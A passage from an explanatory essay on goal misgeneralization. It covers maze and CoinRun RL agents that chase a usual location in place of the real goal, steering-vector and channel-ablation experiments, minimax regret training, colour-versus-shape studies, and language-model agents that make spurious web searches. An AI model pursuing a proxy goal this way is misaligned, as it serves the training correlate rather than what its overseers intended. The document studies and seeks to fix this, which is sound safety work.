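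Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. Grietzer suggested that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at one particular location. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, while adding it would only signal cheese where the network had already detected it. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. The team found that the vector did transfer when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

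Another prediction is that subtracting the vector has the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. This was true in several mazes but not all, so hiding the cheese is a good but incomplete description of what the subtraction does.

Turner described a second vector in the post *Maze-Solving Agents* (2023). Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more attracted to the top right when an open path led closer to that corner of the board. Turner opened such a path in a maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. The cheese stayed where it was, and the mouse was again on its starting square. Adding this top-right vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, including in mazes where it normally stopped well short.

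A top-right vector from one maze often worked in another, but vectors from small mazes could send the mouse to the middle of a large one. This might be because the vector partly encodes a position in the image. The game surrounds small mazes with solid wall to fill the board, so the top-right corner of a small maze is nearer the middle of the image.

| Change to the activations | Effect on the agent |
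|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | Little or none |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Little or none |
| Subtract the cheese vector and add the top-right vector | Both effects together |

Turner could not explain why subtracting the top-right vector failed. The asymmetry of the cheese vector does not hold for every network, because adding it to the n = 6 network made the agent more inclined to go for the cheese in the maze Turner tried.

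The last row of the table surprised the researchers, who had thought the two vectors might interfere with each other. The result suggests that the network can respond to the cheese and the corner separately, but it is only weak evidence against a shared representation of the two. If the network had one map of "places worth reaching", with a peak at the cheese and another at the corner, lowering one peak and raising the other would also produce both effects without cancellation.

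Channel 55 is better evidence on this point because it is positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere. When the cheese is away from the corner, the channel doesn't also mark the corner as cheese.

Vectors like these can't change every kind of choice. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to reach a goal by either of two routes, and it took the upper one 43% of the time. They then tried to make it prefer that route using three existing methods that compare activations from runs along each route, but the share stayed between 41% and 49%. Their own method, which works out how changes in the activations would affect the choice of action, raised it to 82%.

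The comparison fails because the network receives the same observation at the fork whichever route it is about to take. Its activations are therefore identical, and their difference is zero. The maze vectors avoid this problem because each is the difference between activations on two different images. They change what the network represents about the maze, so their success doesn't mean that a similar vector could change a preference between two options that are both in view.

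### A goal or only a location?

Mini and colleagues first described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of the companion post asked why they didn't treat it simply as the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and an agent that wanted cheese would go wherever it believed the cheese to be. On this view, the +5.5 edit creates a false belief and leaves the goal unchanged.

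Grietzer replied that the channels do more than encode the cheese's location. Several track the cheese but seem to feed into different computations, each of which makes the agent more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 affects behaviour only in certain parts of the maze.

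Turner's answer depended more on the meaning of "motivation", which Turner uses for any part of the network's computation that draws the agent to a place that moves with the cheese. By this definition, the agent's motivation changes if we change where it "thinks" the cheese is. Turner also argued that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own.

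The reader accepted that last point but doubted that changing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. Such an agent might make complicated plans, and it would be hard to predict how it would act on a false belief. Turner agreed.

The experiments best fit the more modest description of channel 55, that it tracks the position of the cheese but does not alone determine where the agent goes. If a strong activation in this channel were enough to make the agent pursue a place, the edit should work anywhere in the maze. It often fails far from the route to the corner, so later layers must combine the cheese's position with other information before the agent acts on it.

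Trim and Grayston found a similar pattern with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. In a maze where the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the top right, the area around the cheese was highly salient, yet the agent moved in the opposite direction. They wondered whether it was treating the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese, but when they put the mouse there, it had less than a 10% chance of moving left, towards the cheese. These are single examples, and saliency maps are easy to over-interpret, but they suggest that the network can detect the cheese without the agent going to it.

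Whichever description of channel 55 is right, the n = 5 network still encodes the position of the cheese in its middle layers. The actor receives only the output of the last shared layer, so in the mazes where swapping the 11 channels changed the agent's action, the difference must have reached that layer. In at least those mazes, the shared layers as a whole do not merge states that differ in where the cheese is.

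The signal could still fade in mazes where the agent ignores the cheese. *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze Solving Policy* describes channels near the output that often indicate the way to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. A merge could also happen in the critic. Mini and colleagues measured how their edits affected actions, so the critic might still give similar values to reaching the cheese and reaching the corner.

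### The agent trained with cheese only in the corner

Locating the cheese earned the n = 5 network more reward, so training encouraged channels like 55. The n = 1 network, trained with the cheese always in the same corner, got no extra reward for locating it, so these findings may not apply to that network.

Turner predicted with 80% confidence that the cheese vector would work on at least 7 of the 14 other networks in the family. It worked on all of them except n = 1, whose agent never goes out of its way for the cheese and so had no cheese-seeking to remove. The result for n = 2 was ambiguous, though, because that agent rarely goes towards the cheese even without the vector.

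This fits an actor with the place-only grouping, but it doesn't show whether the layers before the actor have lost the cheese's position. Cheese and empty floor have different colours, and even an untrained convolutional layer will usually respond differently to different colours. The n = 1 network could therefore still carry the cheese's position through some of its layers, even if its actor never uses it.

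To find the layer, if any, at which the n = 1 network loses the position of the cheese, someone could move the cheese around in the input images and train a small classifier, like the one suggested for the coin, on each layer.

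## Direction signals near the maze network's output

Halfway through the n = 5 network, a few channels mark where the cheese is. By its last layers, the network has to turn information about the maze into a move. In July 2023, Jan Betley examined this stage in the post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a final project for the AI safety training programme ARENA. The post looks at the last convolutional layer, which is only two fully connected layers away from the choice of action.

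### Mazes that differ in one wall

Betley made two mazes that differed only in the position of one wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse had to go up in the first maze and right in the second. If part of the network has the same activations for both mazes, it can't encode the difference between the two routes, but a part whose activations change a lot might.

Channel 121 changed the most. Rotating the pair of mazes gave eight mazes, two for each direction. In the two where the way to the cheese was up, the channel's activations added up to 36.7 and 35.3. In the other six, the total was never above 10.4. Betley used the total because the only pattern within the grid was high values around the mouse. Channel 55, halfway through the network, has its high values at the cheese instead.

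The same comparison turned up other direction channels. Channel 73 had a high total when the path to the cheese led right, channel 112 when it led left, and channels 17 and 123 when it led down. Some were less specific, such as channel 21, which responded to both down and left. These labels come from one pair of mazes and its rotations, and Betley checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes.

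Channels like these also exist in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a group of channels in that network that represent the next move, with a separate channel for each direction.

### Where the signals point when the cheese moves

In random 25 by 25 mazes with the cheese in the 5 by 5 training region, the way to the cheese was almost certainly up when the total in channel 121 was above 30. When the cheese was elsewhere, a high total was a much less reliable sign that the way was up.

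To see how this affected the mouse, Betley put it on decision squares and kept only the cases where the channel's total was above 30. Channel 121 had 1,000 such cases with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with it elsewhere. The table shows the share of cases with each outcome. The mouse counts as following the signal if its most likely move was in the signalled direction.

| Outcome | Channel 121 (up), cheese in region | Channel 121 (up), cheese elsewhere | Channel 73 (right), cheese in region | Channel 73 (right), cheese elsewhere |
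|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal points to cheese, mouse follows | 99.5% | 34.7% | 98% | 33% |
| Signal points to cheese, mouse doesn't follow | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Signal points to corner, mouse follows | 0.2% | 60.4% | 0% | 65% |
| Signal points to corner, mouse doesn't follow | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |

When the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse still followed channel 121's direction signal in about 95% of cases, but that signal pointed to the cheese in only 39%. Results for channel 73 were similar.

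Channel 121 depends on where the cheese is, at least when the cheese is near its usual place, so it is not just a corner signal. At a decision square, the cheese and the corner are by definition in different directions. When the cheese was in the training region, the signal at these squares pointed to the cheese 99.5% of the time.

The figures also don't show that the channel is more likely to respond to the corner than to the cheese when the two are in different places. The corner is always above the mouse, to its right, or both, while the cheese can be in any direction. Moving up from these squares may therefore lead to the corner more often than to the cheese. In that case, a channel that responded equally to both would point to the corner more often. To compare the responses, we would need to know how often the channel stays low when moving up leads to the cheese, and how often it stays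 low when moving up leads to the corner.

The signal still carries some information on unfamiliar mazes. At the decision squares where channel 121 was high, up always led to either the cheese or the corner.

Betley points out that decision squares are on average closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region. Some of the difference between the columns could therefore come from distance rather than from whether the cheese is in the training region. Comparing mazes with the same distances would separate the two effects.

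### Why this looks like a merge

Channel 121 could have a total of 35 in two different states. In s₁, the cheese is in the training region and the way to it is up. In s₂, the cheese is in the bottom right, and moving up leads to the corner instead. The final layers learned to favor moving up when the total is high, which was nearly always correct in training. Because the total is the same in both states, the final layers can't use it to distinguish s₂ from s₁.

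The two states need different actions, so merging them is unsafe. But s₂ can't occur in training, so the merge doesn't reduce training reward. The same is true of the place-only grouping on the 3 by 3 grid.

The direction signals near the output are the best evidence for a merge in the n = 5 network. Halfway through, the cheese channels encode the cheese's position separately from the corner's. Near the output, the same signal can represent either "the way to the cheese" or "the way to the corner", and the mouse nearly always follows it.

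The merge is in one channel, but the final layers receive all the channels in that layer. When the cheese was in the training region and channel 121 pointed to the corner, the mouse went another way in three cases out of five. In the same situation with channel 73, the mouse went another way every time. These cases are rare, but they suggest that other channels can give the final layers the right direction even when one channel's signal is wrong.

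Channel 121 is also close to the output, so its signal may reflect only the choice of action, as may a merge found only in the actor. The signal could therefore result from an earlier confusion or from a decision that involved no confusion.

A small classifier, like the one suggested for the coin, could be applied to the whole layer's activations in cases where channel 121 is high. If it distinguished cases where up led to the cheese from cases where up led to the corner, the layer would still separate the two even though the channel had merged them.

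### Switching off the "up" signal

The figures so far are correlations, so Betley tested whether channel 121 affects what the mouse does by setting it to zero throughout each episode. The cheese was in the bottom-right corner of a 15 by 15 maze, so the mouse seldom needed to go up to reach it. If the channel was sending the mouse up towards the wrong corner, zeroing it should help the mouse reach the cheese. Larger mazes would have been a poor test because the unmodified agent almost never reaches cheese in the bottom right of a 25 by 25 maze.

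| Result in 1,000 mazes | Share |
|---|---|
| Both versions reached the cheese | 36.6% |
| Only the version with channel 121 zeroed reached it | 15.7% |
| Only the original reached it | 3.5% |
| Neither reached it | 42.2% |

The success rate rose from about 40% to 52%. The four shares add up to only 98%, but even if the missing 2% were all mazes where only the original succeeded, the modified version would still be about 10 points ahead. Random variation between episodes can't easily explain the increase either, since it should produce about as many losses as gains.

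The experiment shows that channel 121 influences the mouse, often harmfully in these mazes. This alone isn't evidence of a merge, because zeroing a channel that responded only to the corner would also help. The evidence that the channel also helps direct the mouse to the cheese comes from the decision squares in the training region. A matching experiment would zero the channel in those mazes and check whether the mouse then missed cheese that it normally reached by going up.

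The agent still failed in nearly half the mazes after the change, so channel 121 is only part of the problem. At least one other channel, number 71, also seems to signal "up", and the agent can also head for the top right by going right.

The information is also spread over many channels. Betley zeroed 16 channels that seemed important in the original pair of mazes. This changed the action probabilities a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. Zeroing several channels at once is a crude test, because zero isn't a neutral value for all of them. Channel 7, for example, normally ranges from about 20 to 55, so zeroing it gives the final layers an input they don't normally receive.

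### One shared signal or two pulls added together

Betley suggests that the network contains many components that each push towards a particular action. Some push towards the cheese in one maze and towards the corner in another. The last layers add up these pushes, and the mouse moves in the direction with the larger total.

A commenter on the post saw this as an example of shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of separate motivations that different situations activate. Betley agreed that the theory fit well. On this reading, the network may never treat the cheese and the corner as the same thing. One set of circuits could draw the mouse to the cheese and another to the corner, and both could feed into channel 121 because reaching either place sometimes requires going up.

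The mid-network experiments give this reading some support, since subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector produced both effects at once. But more than two pulls may influence the agent's behaviour. In their companion post, Mini and colleagues say they had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal and dismissed behaviour that fitted neither as exceptions, which they later considered a mistake.

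Adding the pulls of the cheese and the corner would still lose information. If the cheese contributes 35 in one maze and the corner contributes 35 in another, channel 121 has the same total in both. The disagreement is therefore about what happens before this channel. Either the network treats the cheese and the corner as interchangeable reasons to go up, as the either-or grouping implies, or it keeps two separate pulls and adds them.

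Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, define two kinds of connection that match these possibilities. In an OR gate, either input is enough to produce the full effect. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share. The difference appears when both inputs are present, as on a stretch of path where up leads to the cheese and the corner alike. With made-up totals for channel 121, the two readings predict:

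| What calls for going up | OR gate | ADDER gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese only | 35 | 35 |
| Corner only | 35 | 35 |
| Both | 35 | 70 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The decision-square results can't distinguish between these columns. The results cover only squares where the cheese and the corner are in different directions, and they treat all totals above 30 the same.

Interventions can tell the gates apart too. Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why one kind of intervention isn't enough. Removing one input to an OR gate while the other is present changes nothing, so the input looks irrelevant. But restoring one input when both are absent brings back the full effect. Chen and colleagues add that an ADDER gate responds to both interventions, since removing an input lowers the total and restoring one raises the total. They developed their method on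 language models, but the logic applies to any network.

In the maze network, the cheese input is easy to remove because researchers can erase the cheese from the image. If going up leads to both the cheese and the corner, erasing the cheese should lower channel 121 under an ADDER gate and leave it unchanged under an OR gate. The corner input is harder to remove, because subtracting the top-right vector had little or no effect on the mouse. Adding that vector does affect the mouse, so researchers could add it with and without cheese in the maze and compare how much channel 121 rises. The rise should be the same in both cases under an ADDER gate, but small or absent under an OR gate when going up already leads to the cheese.

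The result could mislead if the channel has a ceiling, because a sum that levels off at 35 would look exactly like an OR gate. Chen and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their method, which can misclassify ADDER gates when the two interventions differ in scale. Testing weak pulls as well as strong ones would help, because a sum should keep growing until it reaches the ceiling.

Without any intervention, researchers could also record channels 121 and 73 at the same moment at a decision square where the cheese is up and the corner is to the right. If the network selects one destination before this layer, only one channel should be high. Both could be high if the network has separate tendencies to move toward the cheese and toward the corner, in which case the final layers would determine the move.

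The existing results contain a hint of such competition. With the cheese outside the training region, the mouse ignored channel 121 in 4.4 of 39.1 cases (11%) when up led to the cheese, but in only 0.5 of 60.9 (under 1%) when up led to the corner. Something else in the layer may have been pushing towards the corner in the first group. Or the signal may have been weaker in that group, which the table would not show because it treats a total of 31 the same as a total of 50. Channel 73 had no such gap. The mouse followed it in every case where right led to the cheese and in 65 of 67 where right led to the corner.

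### Why the channels respond to the corner

This account is weakest at explaining why channels that point to the cheese in training mazes point to the corner in others. Betley found that the farther the cheese was from the top right, the less likely channel 121 was to show the way to it. This matches how the mouse behaves but doesn't explain it.

Betley's "wild guess" is that the network first learned to go to the top-right corner and only later to the cheese. Once it did well enough in training, there was little pressure to remove the older habit. Similarly, Brown and Young found that agents trained on two goals in sequence still valued features of the first goal after the second stage of training, even when the second goal didn't share them.

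The comparison is loose because those agents' reward changed between stages, while the maze agent's reward stayed the same. Testing the guess would require copies of the network saved at different points in training. If the guess is right, the direction channels in the earliest copies should point to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere in the training region, and those in later copies should point to the cheese in the same mazes.

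## Why training leaves the two states together and what separates them

The groupings in the 3 by 3 example agree on every training state, so the reward can't determine which one the agent learns. That depends on the rest of the learning process.

Shah and colleagues make the same point about learning in general. Two settings of a network's parameters can score equally well on the training data and still behave differently on other data. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting parameters, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others.

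Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in CoinRun and the maze if the inductive biases don't match the intended behaviour. They say it can occur only if the training levels vary enough for the agent to learn robust skills and some proxy agrees with the intended reward in training but differs from it at test. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the conditions don't explain why an agent learns the proxy.

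### Why the usual place may be easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may depend on simpler features, or on features that the network tends to learn more readily. It may also be achieved more often. In each CoinRun level, an agent can touch the coin and reach the end only once, but it can make progress to the right at almost every step.

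A small calculation shows how a stronger signal can take most of the credit for a reward. Suppose the critic's estimate is a weighted sum of two signals that always appear together:

value = a × coin signal + b × wall signal

Both weights start at zero. Each update changes a weight in proportion to the remaining error times that weight's signal. If the coin signal is 1 and the wall signal is 3, the wall's weight b grows three times as fast as the coin's weight a, and the wall's contribution to the value grows nine times as fast as the coin's. When the estimate reaches the correct 10 points, 9 come from the wall and 1 from the coin. The error is then zero, so the weights stop changing. On a test level, the estimate is 9 points for the wall without the coin and 1 point for the coin without the wall.

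The order of learning also matters. If the wall's weight already accounts for all 10 points before the network has a usable coin signal, no error remains to raise the coin's weight. Brown and Young discuss a related process, gradient starvation, in which easily learned features dominate the updates and hinder the network from learning other useful ones.

The end wall is much larger than the coin, so both effects are plausible in CoinRun. Testing for them would require tracking the two signals across training checkpoints.

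### Habits that limit what an agent sees

An agent's own behaviour can also make a fact about the world seem unnecessary. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of that colour at the far end. It can remember the signal, but once it always takes the upper path for green and the lower path for purple, it can choose the goal from its position and forget the signal without losing reward.

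Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents on this maze, then tested them with a patch of ice that made them slip from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the right goal.

Their theory starts from the strictest test for merging, which requires merged states to agree on reward and transitions. They apply it only to the states a policy π visits and the actions it takes there. A grouping φ that passes this weaker test may record fewer facts than any grouping that is valid everywhere. If so, they prove that the policy confounds it, which means that the reward or the next group changes when we intervene. For the reward, the condition is:

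R^π(φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(φ(s)), a)

Here "do" means setting the recorded facts by hand and considering every state that fits them, including states the policy never visits. An agent with the habit always gets +1 at the green goal, but an agent we put there by hand could get +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

The place-only grouping has the same flaw, since the top-right square always gives a reward in training but usually doesn't when the cheese can be anywhere. However, Suau and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues deliberately built this correlation into their training levels, while in policy confounding the agent helps to create it.

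In the altered mazes, the PPO agents' performance rose early in training and then fell as they committed to one route. Agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that reuses stored experience from earlier policies, kept solving both versions, but they got worse too when the store held 10,000 steps instead of 100,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones prevented the decline in the green-and-purple maze, but random noise wasn't enough in another environment.

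None of these remedies would help the CoinRun agent, because its training levels always had the coin at the end. They might help the n = 5 maze agent, whose training mazes include states where the mouse has passed the cheese and reached the corner. The agent would wander into such states often at first but hardly ever once it became skilled, so late training gives it little practice at turning back.

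Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that the advantage, the quantity PPO uses to judge actions, can counteract these habits. For a state s and action a in a group φ(s), it equals:

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P is how often this state and action occur within the group, and Q̃ is the average value of the group's other states and actions. The advantage therefore shrinks as this state and action become more common.

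Suau's example is a corridor where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door. Suppose the agent groups states by its location alone and steps towards the door from the last square. If it has been moving at random, the advantage of that step is 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. If it takes the best action 90% of the time, the figures are 0.006 and −0.994. The rare failure then counts far more than the routine success, which pushes the agent to keep track of the key.

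Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch, which removes this effect. In Suau's experiments, agents trained with rescaling did badly when they started next to the door without the key. The experiments used three simple gridworlds, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments. Even without rescaling, the formula gives extra weight to rare states, so it can't help with a state that never occurs.

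### Levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes precise which training levels can help. Let R be the intended reward and R′ the proxy. A level θ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy there is also best for the intended reward:

argmax V^R′(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ)

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal earns an intended return more than C below the best possible. Only training on such levels can discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy. A maze with the cheese in its usual corner is not C-distinguishing, because an agent that goes to the corner also gets the cheese.

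The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average return. It assumes that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds a policy within ε of the best average. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within ε of the best training average is optimal for the proxy after deployment, and its intended return there is more than βC below the best possible.

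A policy that pursues the proxy on every level, harmfully wherever the level allows it, loses nothing on the non-distinguishing training levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average training loss is at most α. After deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. For example, suppose training gets within 0.02 of the best average, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing with C = 0.5. The policy's average training loss is then at most 0.01, which is within the 0.02 tolerance, but its average loss after deployment is more than 0.5 if every level there is distinguishing.

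When no training level is distinguishing, as with the fixed coin or the fixed cheese, the theorem holds even for ε = 0, so even perfect optimization would allow misgeneralization. The theorem doesn't determine how likely misgeneralization is, since that depends on inductive bias.

The second theorem replaces average return with regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return in the same level:

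G(π; θ) = max over policies π′ of V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks the levels. Any policy within ε of this optimum is also within ε of the best intended return on every mix of levels. The theorem behind this result assumes that the policy sees the whole level, so an ideal policy can have zero regret in every level, and a policy within ε of the ideal has a regret of at most ε in each. A mouse that ignored moved cheese would have much higher regret in some levels, and the adversary would pick those levels.

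The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can produce, and it holds only if the reward is correct in those levels. It also weakens when the agent sees only part of a level, as in CoinRun, because even an ideal policy then has some regret.

### How much variation is enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares the two kinds of training in small mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and 0% and 100% were also tested for comparison. Ordinary training drew levels at random from this mix, and the agents headed for the corner unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing.

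The regret-based methods store the levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible return, and train on them repeatedly. If the agent ignores cheese that has moved, the few levels that expose this mistake build up in the store. All these methods produced agents that went to the cheese even when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method also edits stored levels to make similar ones. When given the best possible return for each level, it worked at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

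When no levels distinguished the goal from its usual place, the regret-based method worked only if its edits could create some that did. In the game with keys and chests, poor estimates of regret made it do worse than ordinary training.

Earlier experiments had varied the training levels in other ways:

| Experiment | Variation in training | Result at test |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Coin at a random place in 2% of levels | Far fewer failures, and fewer still with more random coins |
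| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level | Agent fetched coins anywhere in the level |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Cheese in a top-right region 1 to 16 squares wide | Agent relied on location until the region was quite large |

Shah and colleagues placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so about two thirds of the training coins in the second experiment were near the end but short of it. In the first experiment, few coins were moved, but those could be anywhere in the level.

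Shah and colleagues also tested their fixed-coin agent with invisible coins. It scored almost the same as with visible ones, so it was probably picking up coins by accident. This is further evidence that seeing the coin doesn't attract such an agent.

A little variation in the goal's position during training fixed the CoinRun agent but not the maze agent. In both games, a rule such as "go to the usual region, then look for the object" would have earned full reward in training, so the reward can't explain why only the CoinRun agent learned something more general.

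The difference between the two games may come from how much of the level the agent sees. CoinRun shows only the stretch around the agent, so a coin 80% of the way along can look just like one at 40%, and an agent that has learned to take the first will probably take the second. The maze image shows the whole board, so cheese in the bottom right is in a part of the image where it never appeared during training.

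### Separate groups or changed preferences?

An agent that reliably fetches moved coins must choose different actions depending on where the coin is, so its actor can't be using a place-only grouping. But the researchers trained these agents from scratch on varied levels, so we can't tell from the agents' success whether the original agent's layers had lost the coin's position or had kept it without the actor using it.

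To help answer this, an experimenter could freeze the layers that the original agent's actor and critic share, then retrain only the actor's last layer on levels with moved coins. If the agent learned to fetch the coins, the frozen layers must already have contained enough information about them, and retraining would have changed only how the actor used it. If the agent couldn't learn this, the frozen layers might have lost the coin's position or encoded it in a form that a single layer can't decode.

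Moving the coin during training may also leave part of a wrong goal in place, because a level that distinguishes the true goal from one proxy may not distinguish it from another. In CoinRun, an agent that counts either the coin or the end of the level as success would usually reach a moved coin first and take it, ending the episode with full reward. Random coin placement therefore trains an agent not to ignore the coin, but does little to stop it from also counting the end of the level as success.

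To test for this, someone could start the trained agent near the end wall, with the coin visible behind the agent and slightly farther away than the wall. The mazes are better in this respect because the corner is sometimes closer than the cheese.

### Colour, shape and chance

An object's colour and shape also appear together throughout training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it seemed to have a general preference for colour over shape, but later work found a more arbitrary cause.

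In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) started with the original code and noticed that shrinking the game's images for the network made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They then built a simpler 5 by 5 maze with clearly visible objects and trained over 1,000 agents in it.

In one set of 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line, the agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but many chose the line when it was green.

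This happens because the images encode yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour channel. A green line on a black background is invisible in the red channel. An agent that relies on red would therefore see only the gem, while one that relies on green would see both objects and could choose between them by shape.

With black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and a green one. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Much, but not all, of the apparent choice between colour and shape therefore depended on which colour channel each agent happened to use.

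Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Detailed findings about one CoinRun or maze agent, such as the n = 5 maze network, might likewise not hold for another trained in the same way from a different seed.

### Predicting which features gain value

Brown and Young trained 298 agents, each on one or two goals in sequence, and gave them a choice between two objects in 276 test environments. The agents usually chose by shape rather than colour, the reverse of the original result with the yellow gem. The images may explain the difference, since Brown and Young's were larger and lines didn't disappear in them. Image-processing networks of this kind also tend to rely more on shape than colour in other tasks.

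To predict these preferences from an agent's training, Brown and Young developed a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. A second list, φ, describes an object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for every other feature. The value of the object, and the probability that the agent reaches it when no other object is present, are:

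v = φ · Sw

P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

S is a table of numbers that is the same for all agents. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others.

The simulation repeatedly changes w in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach its training goal. A term weighted by τ rewards some randomness in the agent's choices, which stops the value from growing once it reaches 1/τ. If w starts at zero, the value of another object φ′, as a share of the training goal's value, is:

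share = (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

With the numbers that Brown and Young fitted to their data, this formula gives the following values for an agent trained to reach a red cross:

| Object | Share of the red cross's value |
|---|---|
| Red cross | 100% |
| Blue cross | 63% |
| Red plus | 29% |
| Blue plus | −8% |

In the fitted table, the cross shape has a strength of 8.9 and red has 4.5, so an object that keeps only the shape retains more value than one that keeps only the colour. But the diamond shape has a strength of only 3.5, so shape isn't always stronger than colour.

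Training on the red cross slightly lowers the value of the blue plus, even though the two share no features. Brown and Young call this "feature confusion", where training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. In the fitted table, by contrast, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, a shape that appeared in none of the training goals.

The method has 57 fitted parameters in total for all 298 agents. When an agent clearly preferred one object, the method correctly predicted which one 87.7% of the time. A version without feature confusion fitted the data less well. Brown and Young also fitted the full version only to agents trained on one goal, and it still worked for agents trained on two.

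The method also shows how earlier learning can limit later learning. After an agent trains on a red cross, a red plus already has 29% of the full value, so the agent has less left to learn about the plus shape. Brown and Young found that when their agents' second goal shared a feature with the first, the second goal's other feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have.

In this model, the agent doesn't have to confuse "red" with "cross", even though the two always appear together. Training pushes their combined value up to a target, and S determines how that value is divided between them. The same could be true of an object and its usual place, but Brown and Young didn't test places, and they trained each agent only once.

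### Finding both goals in unlabelled levels

Moving the coin during training works because the agent receives rewards on the new levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without any rewards on such levels. Their method, ACE, aims at concept extrapolation, which means extending what an agent has learned to situations where its old concepts become ambiguous.

The agent trained with the coin at the end of each level. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent mostly moved right, and it saved images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one that matched reaching the right-hand end and one that matched getting the coin.

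A person can choose between the two guesses by looking at an example image for each. After this choice, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the levels with moved coins, using the chosen guess as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues compared four agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
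| ACE, maximizing the average of both guesses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

In the new levels, the coin can be somewhere other than the end of the level, and the person supplies the missing fact of which one matters. ACE is proprietary and the paper doesn't describe how the algorithm works, so outsiders can't tell why it produces these two guesses and not others. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

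### Language-model agents that search for no reason

A similar failure occurs in language-model agents that choose between tools. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Spurious Tool Use*, 2026) trained agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running Python code. In some training runs, every factual question carried an irrelevant tag that looked like an entry in a web index.

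When tested on one set of school maths problems, the agent searched the web 40.1% of the time if the problem had the tag and 0.9% of the time if it didn't. On harder problems, the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%. The agent evidently treated many tagged maths problems like tagged factual questions, though it still didn't search on most of them.

Attaching code-like tags to the maths problems in training had little effect on how often agents ran Python for factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the agents had learned each task. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on the maths problems barely changed. This fits Langosco and colleagues' condition that an agent needs robust skills before it can misgeneralize a goal.

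The meaning of the tag mattered too. Code-like tags on the factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points, even though the agents had learned that task well. As with colour and shape, an agent can learn to rely on one cue more easily than another even when both predict the reward equally well.

An unnecessary search often doesn't harm the final answer, so rewarding correct answers barely discourages it. Yang and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. Searches on tagged maths problems fell to almost zero, even though training still included no tagged maths problems. The penalty may have worked because it also applied to needless searches on tagged factual questions, which would make the tag a less reliable sign that searching will increase the reward.

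## Whether merging is the right explanation

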